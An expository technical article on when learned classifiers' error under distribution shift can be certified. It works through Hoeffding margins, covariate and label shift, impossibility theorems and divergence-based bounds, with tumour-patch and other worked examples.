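# Certified bounds on excess risk under distribution shift: which guarantees for learned predictors can be verified, and where they fail

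## What a certificate under distribution shift claims

A predictor in machine learning is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and guesses its label. Developers fit the function to labelled examples and test it on further examples from the same pool. The test score is a fair guide to performance on future inputs as long as they come from the same distribution, meaning that inputs and labels occur together with the same probabilities as before. The distribution often changes, for example when the developer sells the predictor to a new customer, the camera changes or the population ages. This is called distribution shift, and the old test score may no longer indicate how well the predictor performs after it. A certificate under distribution shift is a proved upper bound on the predictor's error in the new conditions, where every term in the bound is measured,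 computed from the predictor or declared in advance.

A clear example is Camelyon17, one of the datasets of real shifts collected in *WILDS* (2020). It consists of small square patches cut from microscope images of lymph nodes at five hospitals, each labelled by whether it contains tumour tissue. About half do, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained a standard image network from scratch on patches from three of the hospitals. The network was right on 96.6% of other patches from those three hospitals, but on only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the remaining two.

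Newer, larger models still have this problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes De Jong and colleagues' evaluation of ten large pathology models. For all but one, the medical centre an image came from could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy, and the models' mistakes tended to be related to the centre. The drop in performance also varies widely. In a review of six radiology studies, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, one classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals, while another's specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% on an older group of trauma patients. A buyer could not have told from the original scores which drop to expect. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, similarly says in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers mostly evaluate AI devices with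 retrospective tests and static benchmarks, which were not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

### Risk, risk gap and excess risk

The source, P, is the distribution of patches at the three training hospitals, and the target, Q, is the distribution at a new hospital. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor f on a distribution is its expected loss there, which for 0-1 loss is the error rate. For the tumour network, the measured source risk R_P(f) is 0.034, and the measured target risk R_Q(f) at the harder of the two new hospitals is 0.327.

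Risk is the average loss, so what it measures depends on the loss chosen. The radiology classifier that lost 24 points of specificity had almost the same sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, before (85%) and after (86%). An overall error rate combines missed cases with false alarms, so a hospital that worries mainly about missed tumours should want a bound on a loss that counts only those.

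Researchers use "excess risk" to mean two different things, depending on what they subtract from target risk. The first is the risk gap, R_Q(f) − R_P(f), which measures how much worse the same predictor does after the shift. For the tumour network it is about 0.293. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) call this "excess risk under shift" in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*. In most of learning theory, excess risk compares the predictor with a better one on the same target. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) and *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (2023) subtract the error of the best possible classifier. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) subtracts the loss of the best fit within the model class when no member of the class is exactly right. From here on, excess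 risk means target risk minus the lowest target risk that any predictor in the class could reach. If the best network of the same design would still get 5% of patches wrong at the new hospital, the tumour network's excess risk there is 0.277.

A bound on target risk also bounds the risk gap and the excess risk. If R_Q(f) ≤ B, subtracting the source risk from each side shows that the risk gap is at most B − R_P(f). The excess risk is at most B because the lowest reachable target risk cannot be negative. However, a small risk gap or a small excess risk does not imply a small target risk. A predictor that is equally bad on the source and the target has a risk gap of zero. And if a hospital's slides have faded so much that no network can read them, a useless predictor may have almost no excess risk. Certificates bound the target risk because that is what matters to the patient.

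### What can change between two hospitals

The joint probability of an input x and a label y factors as either p(x)·p(y | x) or p(y)·p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y | x), does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. An older population or a different mix of tissue types at a hospital would also cause covariate shift, provided that any given patch has the same label distribution in both places.

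Covariate shift requires p(y | x) to stay fixed, and a new scanner or a stronger stain can break that condition. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this kind of change acquisition shift. A shade of purple that marked crowded tumour cells under the old stain may be ordinary tissue under the new one. The same pixels then carry a different probability of tumour, so p(y | x) has changed, even though pathologists would still give each tissue sample the same label. Label-preserving shift is a better description of the stain example, because each sample's image changes but its label does not. Covariate shift and label-preserving shift support different proofs, and a certificate for one can fail under the other.

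In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, a referral centre sees more tumours than a screening clinic. The effect on error is comparatively limited, as the tumour network shows. On balanced data, overall error is the average of the error rates on tumour and healthy patches. If that average is 3.4%, neither rate can exceed 6.8%. Label shift only changes the weights in the average, so it cannot by itself push the error above 6.8% or explain the measured 21.3% and 32.7%.

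The labelling rule can also change, which many authors call concept shift. In medical imaging, this may come from a new annotation policy or from annotators with different experience. It is the hardest kind of shift to bound because the images need not change. If the new hospital coded tumour as 0 and healthy as 1, and the old hospitals did the reverse, a network with 96.6% accuracy would have 3.4% on the same patches, and inspecting the images would not reveal the problem.

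### The form of the bound

Most certificates share one shape:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + penalty(shift metric, model, sample size, failure probability)

The shift metric measures how far the target distribution is from the source. Gokavarapu and colleagues propose this form as the standard for a checkable theory of learning under shift, where every quantity in the penalty can be observed from data or computed from the model's parameters.

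Some ingredients are measurements, such as the error on labelled source examples, the number of examples, n, and, if target images are available, a distance between the source and target images. Others are computed from the network without any data. The usual one is a Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change of the input. Software can derive an upper limit on it from the network's weights.

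Someone must declare the remaining inputs, which are the failure probability δ, the kind of shift the bound is for and, if there is no target sample, the radius ρ. The radius is the largest value of the shift metric that the certificate covers. The choice of δ cannot be false, since it only sets how often the user will tolerate being misled by an unlucky sample. The other declarations can be, because the hospital may lie outside the declared radius, or its shift may not be the covariate shift that was declared.

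A theorem that bounds target error is not a certificate if its terms cannot be estimated. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) observes that theoretical results usually bound target error by source error plus a measure of the shift, but that the terms in existing bounds for a changed labelling rule are not estimable. Such a bound may be true, but nobody can calculate its right-hand side, so it cannot help a hospital decide whether to switch the system on.

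Even the source risk in the formula is not directly observable, because a test set is only a sample. The standard tool for closing this distance is Hoeffding's inequality. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the n test examples are independent draws from P, the probability that the true risk exceeds the measured risk by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

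R_P(f) ≤ measured source risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.605. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect, since with the same n the margin is still below 0.019 at δ = 0.001.

Vadlamani and colleagues had 33,560 validation patches from the training hospitals, for which the formula gives a margin of 0.008. That margin is too small, because they also used these patches to pick the best version of the network from its training run, and this form of Hoeffding's inequality requires a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Dividing δ by the number of versions compared corrects for this, and with one version for each of the ten passes through the training data, the margin rises only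 to 0.010. A more serious problem is that the patches are not independent. The dataset comes from 50 slides, 20 of them from the two target hospitals, which leaves 30 from the training hospitals. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan. If the slide is the real unit of sampling, n is at most 30 and the margin is at least 0.28. An evaluator who counts patches would issue a confident bound on source risk that the data do not support, even if there were no shift.

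### Sound, vacuous, and accurate on average

A certificate is sound if, when its stated assumptions hold, it falls below the true target risk with at most the stated small probability δ. Soundness alone does not make a certificate useful. The statement "the error rate is at most 100%" is sound for every predictor at every hospital, but it is vacuous, and so are many bounds from respectable theory. For example, some bounds add a penalty equal to the radius times a Lipschitz constant. If the loss is proved to change by at most 50 per unit of movement in the image, a radius of 0.02 already gives a penalty of 1, so the bound is at least 100% whatever the source risk. In the tumour task, a bound of 60% would technically not be vacuous, but random guessing has an error rate of 50%, so only bounds below 50% are useful in practice.

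A sound bound cannot be lower than the predictor's actual risk, so any that covers the harder hospital must be at least 32.7%. The penalty it adds to the source risk of 3.4% must be at least 29 points. If a method reported a bound of 10% there, at least one of its assumptions would be false or its sample would be very unrepresentative.

Many tools for the same job come with no such guarantee. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which estimates a classifier's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled images. A classifier assigns a probability to the class it picks, and the average of these probabilities over the new images is a natural estimate of its accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so MOVAL first rescales the probabilities, separately for each class, until they match the network's performance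 on labelled source data. It also combines several measures of confidence. Across 6,572 test settings, MOVAL outperformed earlier methods in several areas, and it cut the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

This is useful, but it is only an estimate, because the rescaling makes confidence match accuracy at the old hospitals and nothing guarantees that the two will still match at a new one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared earlier estimators of this sort across many shifts and found them good on average but badly wrong for a sizeable fraction of individual shifts. They usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower, which is when a hospital would most need a reliable estimate. An estimator can have an average error of zero and still be ten points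 too optimistic at half of all hospitals, if it is ten points too pessimistic at the other half.

A certificate with a false assumption seems no safer than a bad estimate, but its user knows which condition to worry about. Estimators have conditions too. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they commonly assume that p(y | x) is unchanged, and the field has mostly studied them under strong assumptions about where the change originates. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that anyone who relies on an estimator because it worked in past experiments is implicitly assuming that whatever made it work will hold next time. Their own bound also needs an assumption, which they state explicitly and which explains the "almost" in their paper's title.

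### What one knows about the target

How much a certificate has to assume depends on what the new hospital has handed over.

Sometimes the new hospital has provided no data, perhaps because the developer wants a guarantee before there is a buyer. Then the only option is to choose a radius ρ and bound the risk for every target within it. The resulting guarantee is that the error is at most B if the new hospital is no further than ρ from the old ones. Even with a correct proof, this guarantee can be empty, because there are no data to check whether the new hospital meets the condition.

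More often the hospital can share images but has no labels for them, because labelling takes a pathologist's time. With an unlabelled sample, the developer can measure the shift in the inputs and estimate the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is under the target than under the source. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies one such problem. The system must answer at least a set share of the target's cases by itself, keep the error rate among those answers below a set limit, and prove both, or else refuse to certify. Under covariate shift, labelled source examples support the guarantee on errors, and unlabelled target examples support the guarantee on the share answered. In an audit of 1,024 configurations, the procedure with exact density ratios certified 583, while the one that had to estimate them certified only 8. Neither issued a false certificate.

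Unlabelled images, however many, cannot determine how the new hospital labels them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that guarantees without target labels require some assumption linking source and target.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to Q as well as to P, so 500 labelled patches from the new hospital, where the network will be used, bound the target risk to within 0.068 of its measured value at δ = 0.01. The developer needs no shift metric and no assumption about what changed, but the patches must be drawn independently from that hospital.

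## Why unlabelled target data cannot certify risk without assumptions

Unlabelled images from a new hospital show the developer what the hospital's patches look like, but not which of them contain tumour. Suppose the developer had unlimited data, and so knew exactly both the source distribution, including its labels, and how often each image occurs at the new hospital. Without an assumption about the target labels, the only sound upper bound on the network's target error would still be 100%.

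For any number r between 0 and 1, there is a possible target where the images have the observed frequencies and each image's true label differs from the network's answer with probability r. This target fits everything the developer knows, because the source is unchanged and the target images came without labels. The network's error on it is exactly r. The same observations therefore fit any error from 0% to 100%, so an upper bound that holds for all these targets has to be 100%.

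Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source distribution and the target inputs determine the target accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible labelling rule p(y | x) on the target. If only one rule is possible, we can compute the accuracy from it. If two different rules are possible, a classifier can choose, at each input, the label whose probability under rule 1 exceeds its probability under rule 2 by the most. This classifier is more accurate under rule 1 than under rule 2, and the data do not determine which rule is true.

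A certificate must hold for every labelling rule that the assumptions allow. The assumptions may allow many such rules, as long as the classifier does tolerably well under all of them.

### One set of observations, two error rates

Covariate shift and label shift are the two most common assumptions. In the following example, each leaves only one possible labelling rule, and the two rules differ.

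Suppose a patch has only one feature, which takes the value a (crowded nuclei) or b (sparse nuclei). In the source, half the patches contain tumour. The value a occurs in 90% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier outputs "tumour" on a and "healthy" on b, so it is wrong on healthy patches with a (15% of source patches) and tumour patches with b (5%), for a source error of 0.20. At the new hospital, a occurs in 84% of patches, compared with 60% in the source.

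Under covariate shift, a patch with a given value is as likely to contain tumour in the target as in the source. In the source, 25% of patches with value a are healthy and 12.5% of patches with value b contain tumour, so the target error is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.23.

Under label shift, the frequency of a stays at 90% among tumours and 30% among healthy patches, and only the share of tumours, t, can change. Solving 0.9t + 0.3(1 − t) = 0.84 gives t = 0.9. The classifier misses 10% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 30% of healthy patches, so its target error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12.

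| | a, tumour | a, healthy | b, tumour | b, healthy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Target under covariate shift | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Target under label shift | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

In both target rows, a adds up to 0.84 and b to 0.16, and the developer can see only these totals. The classifier has got worse under one assumption and much better under the other. The developer could tell the two cases apart by knowing the share of tumours, which is 65% in one and 90% in the other, but not by collecting more unlabelled images. A hospital may know this share from its records.

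Garg and colleagues use a continuous version of this example, with a bell curve for each class, to show that no method of estimating accuracy, including their own, can be right under both covariate shift and label shift. They also state that every classifier has different errors under the two shifts, which is slightly too strong. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the curves, symmetry makes both errors equal to the source error. The errors differ at any other cut-off, so the impossibility result still holds.

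A developer who is sure that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which, can still certify the larger of the two errors, here 0.23, as an upper bound. Label shift would give the larger error if a had fallen to 36% of patches, with 0.28 compared with 0.17 under covariate shift. If both kinds of shift happen at once, the true error can be higher than both numbers.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the frequency of a must stay between 30% and 90%, so a hospital where it is 95% has not undergone pure label shift. But unlabelled data cannot refute the covariate shift assumption if every target input also occurs in the source, because combining any new frequencies of a and b with the old label probabilities gives a valid distribution.

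### Covariate shift without overlap

The covariate shift assumption gave a definite answer above because a and b both occur in the source. It does not constrain the label probabilities for an input that never occurs there. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves two theorems that rely on this gap. In its setting, a learning algorithm can draw any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and it outputs a predictor for the target.

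Their basic construction uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source distribution is uniform on the odd-numbered points, and the target distribution is uniform on the even-numbered ones. Every odd point has label 0, while the even points either all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because the source and target share no points.

The two distributions are also close by a standard measure, which is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs on which two predictors in the class disagree. Here each predictor cuts the line at one threshold, so these sets are intervals. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the probabilities differ by at most 0.001.

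The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and its predictor is right on each even point in exactly one of them. The two target errors therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. So for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Covariate shift and similar inputs together are therefore not enough to guarantee a low target error.

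The same argument applies to certificates. Suppose a procedure issues a bound that is sound with probability at least 1 − δ under each labelling. The data have the same distribution under both labellings, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ the bound covers both errors. In that case the bound is at least 50%, the error rate of random guessing, even though the inputs are close.

The other theorem drops the assumption that the source and target inputs are close, and assumes instead that some predictor in the class has low combined error on source and target. Suppose the source is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where the label is 0. The target lies entirely between 0.99 and 1, where its points interleave with the source points as before. If the target labels are all 1, the predictor that always outputs 1 is perfect on the target and wrong on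 2% of the source. If they are all 0, a predictor that switches to 0 at 0.97 is perfect on the target and wrong on 1% of the source. A good joint predictor exists in both cases, but it cannot be identified from the labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

The popular remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target can fail in the same example. Reweighting concentrates on the last stretch, where the source labels are 1, so it picks the predictor that outputs 1. That predictor is right on every target point in one case and wrong on all of them in the other. Ordinary training picks the predictor that switches at 0.97, and its results in the two cases are reversed.

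Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" here. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good joint predictor are together sufficient without covariate shift, and the two theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either. Their conclusion concerns only these three assumptions. Covariate shift does matter once the inputs overlap, as the example with a and b shows.

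### Overlap without repeated inputs

The difficulty can persist even when the source and target do not occupy disjoint sets of points. Giving each target point a tiny probability in the source formally restores overlap, but changes nothing in practice because no realistic source sample would contain those points. The density ratio is then finite but enormous. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even requiring a small density ratio can leave the problem practically unsolvable.

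The conditions are about as favourable as they could be. Covariate shift holds, and each input has a fixed label. No input is more than twice as likely under the target as under the source. The algorithm is also given that all target inputs have the same label, so one labelled target example would reveal the label of every target input.

*Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full proof. It splits a finite set of N inputs into two halves, A and B, without telling the algorithm how. The source is uniform over all N inputs, with label 0 on A and label 1 on B. The target is uniform over one of the halves, so to find its label, the algorithm must work out which half the target inputs came from. Because the split is arbitrary, an input's identity alone doesn't reveal its half, and the algorithm can learn this only from target inputs that also appear in the labelled source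 sample.

Such repeats are rare until the samples are large, for the same reason that it takes 23 people to have an even chance of a shared birthday. Under Urner's bound, no algorithm can succeed when the two samples together contain fewer than √(N ln 2) − 1 examples, if the permitted error and the permitted failure probability add up to at most 1/4.

A patient record with 40 yes-or-no fields has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so this requirement is about 873,000 examples. Ten more fields multiply it by 32. The same limit applies to certifying the classifier that always outputs 0. Its target error is either 0% or 100%, and the data provide no evidence for either value until an input repeats.

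In this construction, the label of one input reveals nothing about the label of any other. A fair objection is that two almost identical patches of real images usually have the same label, and an assumption of this kind could help. A second objection is that all these results concern the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average over tasks, each consisting of a source, a target and a labelling rule, drawn from a known probability distribution. They prove that the uncertainty about the target labels that remains after observing the data sets a minimum on the average risk of any algorithm.

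For the odd and even points, the result depends on how likely each labelling was beforehand. If they were equally likely, no algorithm can average below 50% error. If one had a probability of 99%, always predicting with that labelling gives an average error of 1%. A certificate is supposed to hold for each hospital, but this average combines 99 hospitals where every answer is right with one where every answer is wrong. The developer also has to specify the distribution over tasks, and the hospital has no obvious way to check it.

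### Assumptions that restore an answer

Under covariate shift, a limit on the density ratio bounds the target error, as Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. If no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, the target error is at most twice the source error. This does not contradict the hardness theorem, because in Urner's construction a predictor that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of the source, which makes the bound a vacuous 100%. The tumour network has a source error of 3.4%, so its bound would be 6.8%. The measured errors of 21.3% and 32.7% are far higher, so at those hospitals either some images are much more than twice as common as in the source or covariate shift does not hold.

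Where does the limit of two come from? A finite sample cannot verify it input by input, because most inputs never appear in the sample. Urner proves that unlabelled samples can verify a weaker version, which compares the two distributions on larger regions such as boxes. To make use of it, one has to assume that nearby inputs tend to have the same label. Let φ(r) be a declared limit on the share of target inputs that lie within distance r of a differently labelled input. Scale the d features to lie between 0 and 1, and divide the space into boxes with side γ. Suppose that each box has at least C times as much probability in the source as in the target. Then a predictor that copies the label of the nearest of m source examples has an expected target error of at most

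φ(γ√d) + 1 / (2.718 · C · m · γ^d)

The φ term covers target inputs whose box contains a source example with the wrong label. The fraction covers those whose box contains no source example. With two features, γ = 0.1, C = 0.5 and 10,000 source examples, the fraction is about 0.007. With ten features and the same γ and C, bringing it below 1 would take more than 7 billion source examples. Urner shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because a fine grid of points inside the space recreates the hard problem.

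Unlabelled target data can reduce the number of labelled examples needed. Suppose the algorithm knows a class containing a perfect target predictor whose boundary keeps a margin from the target inputs, and the true labels keep the same margin. The algorithm can then divide the input space into boxes, discard source examples in boxes where no target input has landed, and fit a predictor to the rest. This brings the number of labelled examples back to roughly what ordinary learning requires, as Ben-David and Urner stress, but the unlabelled sample has to reach nearly every box where target inputs are likely to fall. For a margin of 0.1, there are 200 boxes with two features and 10¹⁵ with ten.

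A known formula for the labelling rule can provide a guarantee without overlap. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists overlap and a known parametric form as the two usual routes to a guarantee under covariate shift. For example, if the probability of tumour is known to follow a logistic curve in some measurement, the source data can determine the curve's parameters, and the curve then gives the probability at values the source never contained. The guarantee depends on the formula being correct at those values, where nobody has checked it.

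*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) replaces the choice between covariate shift and label shift with a less restrictive assumption called sparse joint shift. The labels and at most m of the d features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and the changed features must stay the same. In one example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Departures rise in some states and fall in others, while the other features keep the same distribution among customers with the same outcome in the same state.

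The tumour example can be extended to show how this can identify the labels. Suppose each patch also comes with a blood test, which is positive for 80% of tumour patches and 20% of healthy ones, whether the patch has a or b. The developer declares that the label and the nuclei feature may shift together, but that these test rates will not. Let s be the share of target patches with a that contain tumour. The share of these patches that test positive must be 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s), and the developer can observe it without labels. If it is 65%, then s = 0.75, as under covariate shift. If it is about 78%, then s is about 0.96, as under label shift. Values in between indicate shifts that are neither. Repeating the calculation for b gives the rest of the labelling rule, and therefore the error.

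This works only because the test behaves differently on tumour and healthy patches. If it were positive for 50% of both, every value of s would fit. The general theorem likewise requires the distributions of the unchanged features to be linearly independent across the classes, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others. The theorem also covers the case where the developer does not know which features shifted, provided that m is less than half of d. Otherwise, the features assumed to have shifted under two rival explanations could together include every feature, leaving none to distinguish between the explanations. In the original example with one feature, m must be 0, which is label shift.

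On datasets with natural shifts, the SEES method estimated performance with up to 66% less error than standard approaches. It gives an estimate but no upper bound for finite samples. A certificate based on it would need a margin for sampling error and would still have to state the assumption that the shift is sparse.

### Conditions that have not occurred yet

So far the developer has at least had images from the target. If the target lies in the future, even those are missing. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a world that switches between a calm regime and a crisis regime, such as a stock market or a hospital before and during an epidemic. Let π be the share of crisis data in training and p the probability that a crisis comes next, given that conditions are calm now. For a fixed predictor with error R₀ in calm conditions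 and R₁ in a crisis,

future risk − training risk = (p − π)(R₁ − R₀)

This follows by algebra, since both risks are weighted averages of R₀ and R₁. But a developer with only calm data knows neither p nor R₁.

For that case Poudel proves a lower bound by the same kind of argument as for the odd and even points. Two possible crises call for different predictions, and calm data look the same whichever one is coming. Let Δ measure how well the predictors in the class can separate crisis inputs from calm ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In Poudel's theorem, the unavoidable excess risk under the worse of the two crises is p·Δ, however large the calm sample is. This constant appears to be too large by a factor of two when crisis and calm inputs are perfectly separable, because an algorithm that guesses at random on crisis inputs is wrong on only half of them, whichever crisis occurs.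 The excess risk still does not shrink as calm data accumulate, but it does shrink once the training data include some crises.

Poudel also shows that a bound that must hold for every plausible p has to exceed the measured training error, plus the usual sampling margin, by at least |p − π|·Δ, less a small allowance for error in estimating π. With no crises in training, Δ = 0.93 and a 5% chance of a crisis, this extra margin is 4.65 percentage points. If the developer can only say that the chance is at most 30%, it is about 28 points. The certificate has to include the extra margin even if no crisis arrives and the predictor's risk never changes.

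Poudel tested the penalty on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, training on eight years and evaluating on the next two. When the penalty was computed with the share of crisis days that actually followed, it had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the change in risk. The change in risk was also calculated from that share, so the two quantities have a factor in common, which weakens this evidence. A more informative test used only what was known at the end of training, and the correlation fell to 0.084, which was not distinguishable from zero. A classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly (Δ was about 0.93), but the training years gave no usable estimate of how many crisis days were coming.

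## Bounds from disagreement within a model class

The impossibility theorems left one pair of assumptions that does guarantee a low target error: the source and target inputs are similar, and some single classifier does well on both distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turned this pair into an inequality:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

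Here d(P, Q) measures how much the inputs differ between P and Q, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier on both distributions. The inequality holds for every classifier f in a class H, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of one design. It does not assume covariate shift. Many methods for adapting a classifier to unlabelled target data start from it.

### How the inequality follows

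Two classifiers disagree on an input if they give it different labels. Let D_P(f, g) be the share of source inputs on which f and g disagree, and D_Q(f, g) the share of target inputs. Measuring either share requires only the outputs of the two classifiers, not the true labels.

The HΔH-divergence, d(P, Q), is twice the largest value of |D_P(g, g′) − D_Q(g, g′)| over all pairs g, g′ in H. The disagreement between any two classifiers in H therefore changes by at most half the divergence from source to target. For the odd and even points in the previous section, the change was at most 0.001.

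The joint error λ is the minimum of R_P(g) + R_Q(g) over all g in H, and h* is the classifier that attains it.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for errors. If f is wrong on an input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree. Likewise, if f and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This gives three steps:

1. On the target, R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h*) + D_Q(f, h*), by the triangle inequality.
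2. Both f and h* belong to H, so D_Q(f, h*) ≤ D_P(f, h*) + ½ d(P, Q), by the definition of the divergence.
3. On the source, D_P(f, h*) ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(h*), by the triangle inequality again.

Substituting the third line into the second and the second into the first gives R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

The example of patches with crowded nuclei (a) or sparse nuclei (b) shows how loose the bound can be. Let H contain all four classifiers on this two-valued feature. The frequency of a rises from 60% to 84%, so half the divergence is 0.24. The classifier that outputs "tumour" on a and "healthy" on b has the lowest joint error in both versions. Its source error is 0.20, and its target error is 0.23 under covariate shift and 0.12 under label shift, so λ is 0.43 or 0.32. The bound on its target error is then 0.87 or 0.76. Since f is h* here, its target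 error is exactly R_Q(h*), and the bound exceeds this by twice the source error plus half the divergence.

### Which terms the developer can estimate

We can estimate the source risk from labelled source examples. We can also estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs from both distributions if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. This is an advantage over the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of all sets of inputs, because we cannot estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

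The number of inputs can still be a problem. With m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension v, the bound needs an extra margin of

4 √( (2v ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ )

Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers to decide whether a review was positive. The classifiers used 1,600 word and phrase counts, so v was 1,601, and there were 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews, the margin is about 9.7, and a margin of 1 is enough to make the bound vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews per product type. The experiment, which was meant to compare the shape of the bound with the shape of the real error curve, left this margin out.

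The divergence is also a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and nobody can search all pairs of neural networks. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) points out that an incomplete search therefore gives only a lower bound on the divergence, but a certificate needs an upper bound. If an optimiser finds a pair whose disagreement changes by 0.1, another pair's may change by 0.6, and a bound computed with 0.1 could be below the true error.

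An incomplete search can, however, prove that the bound is useless. Suppose H includes a constant classifier that labels every input "source". The class of linear classifiers does, and so do most classes of networks. Any other classifier in H disagrees with the constant one on exactly the inputs it labels "target". Suppose a classifier in H, trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, is right on 95% of each. It labels 95% of target inputs and 5% of source inputs "target", so half the divergence is at least 0.90. For the tumour network, with a source error of 0.034, the bound is then at least 0.934 before adding λ, even if the network makes no mistakes at the new hospital.

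If accuracy at this task is A, half the divergence is at least 2A − 1, so an accuracy of 75% is enough to raise the bound to 50%. Accuracy at telling hospitals apart is often much higher, as it was with all but one of the pathology models described earlier. The cue may be a tint that the tumour classifier ignores, but the divergence covers every pair of predictors in the class, including pairs that rely on the tint.

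The divergence also does not distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Dong and colleagues compare two adaptation problems for which it equals 1. Their measure of the remaining uncertainty about the target labels is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other.

A smaller class H would reduce the divergence but usually increase λ. If H contains only "always tumour" and "always healthy", the divergence is zero, because the two classifiers disagree on every input in both distributions. But if half the patches in each distribution contain tumour, both classifiers are wrong on half the patches in each, so λ is 1. If H contains every possible classifier, half the divergence equals the total variation distance.

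### The joint error needs target labels

λ includes the target error of h*, so unlabelled data cannot determine it. In the example of odd and even points, λ is 0 if the even points have the same label as the odd ones and about 1 if they do not. A developer who assumes that λ is small rules out the second case without knowing whether it holds.

There is sometimes a good argument that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues expect one classifier to work well for all product reviews, because words of praise are positive whether the product is a book or a frying pan, so they treat λ as negligible in that task. But they also note that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Certification has the same problem, because labels that can bound the target error of h* can also bound the target error of f directly. The inequality is therefore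 a certificate only if the developer declares a limit on λ, and the certificate can fail if λ exceeds that limit.

Most later bounds have the same gap. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds and found that 22 contained terms that could not be estimated from the available data, even assuming covariate shift and overlap. None of the 25 papers had computed its whole bound.

One of these bounds, by Germain and colleagues, avoids the search over pairs. It applies to a predictor that draws a classifier at random for each input. With two classes, the error of this predictor equals half the probability that two drawn classifiers disagree, plus the probability that both are wrong. We can measure the change in the first term without labels by sampling pairs. The change in the second term replaces λ, and measuring it still requires target labels.

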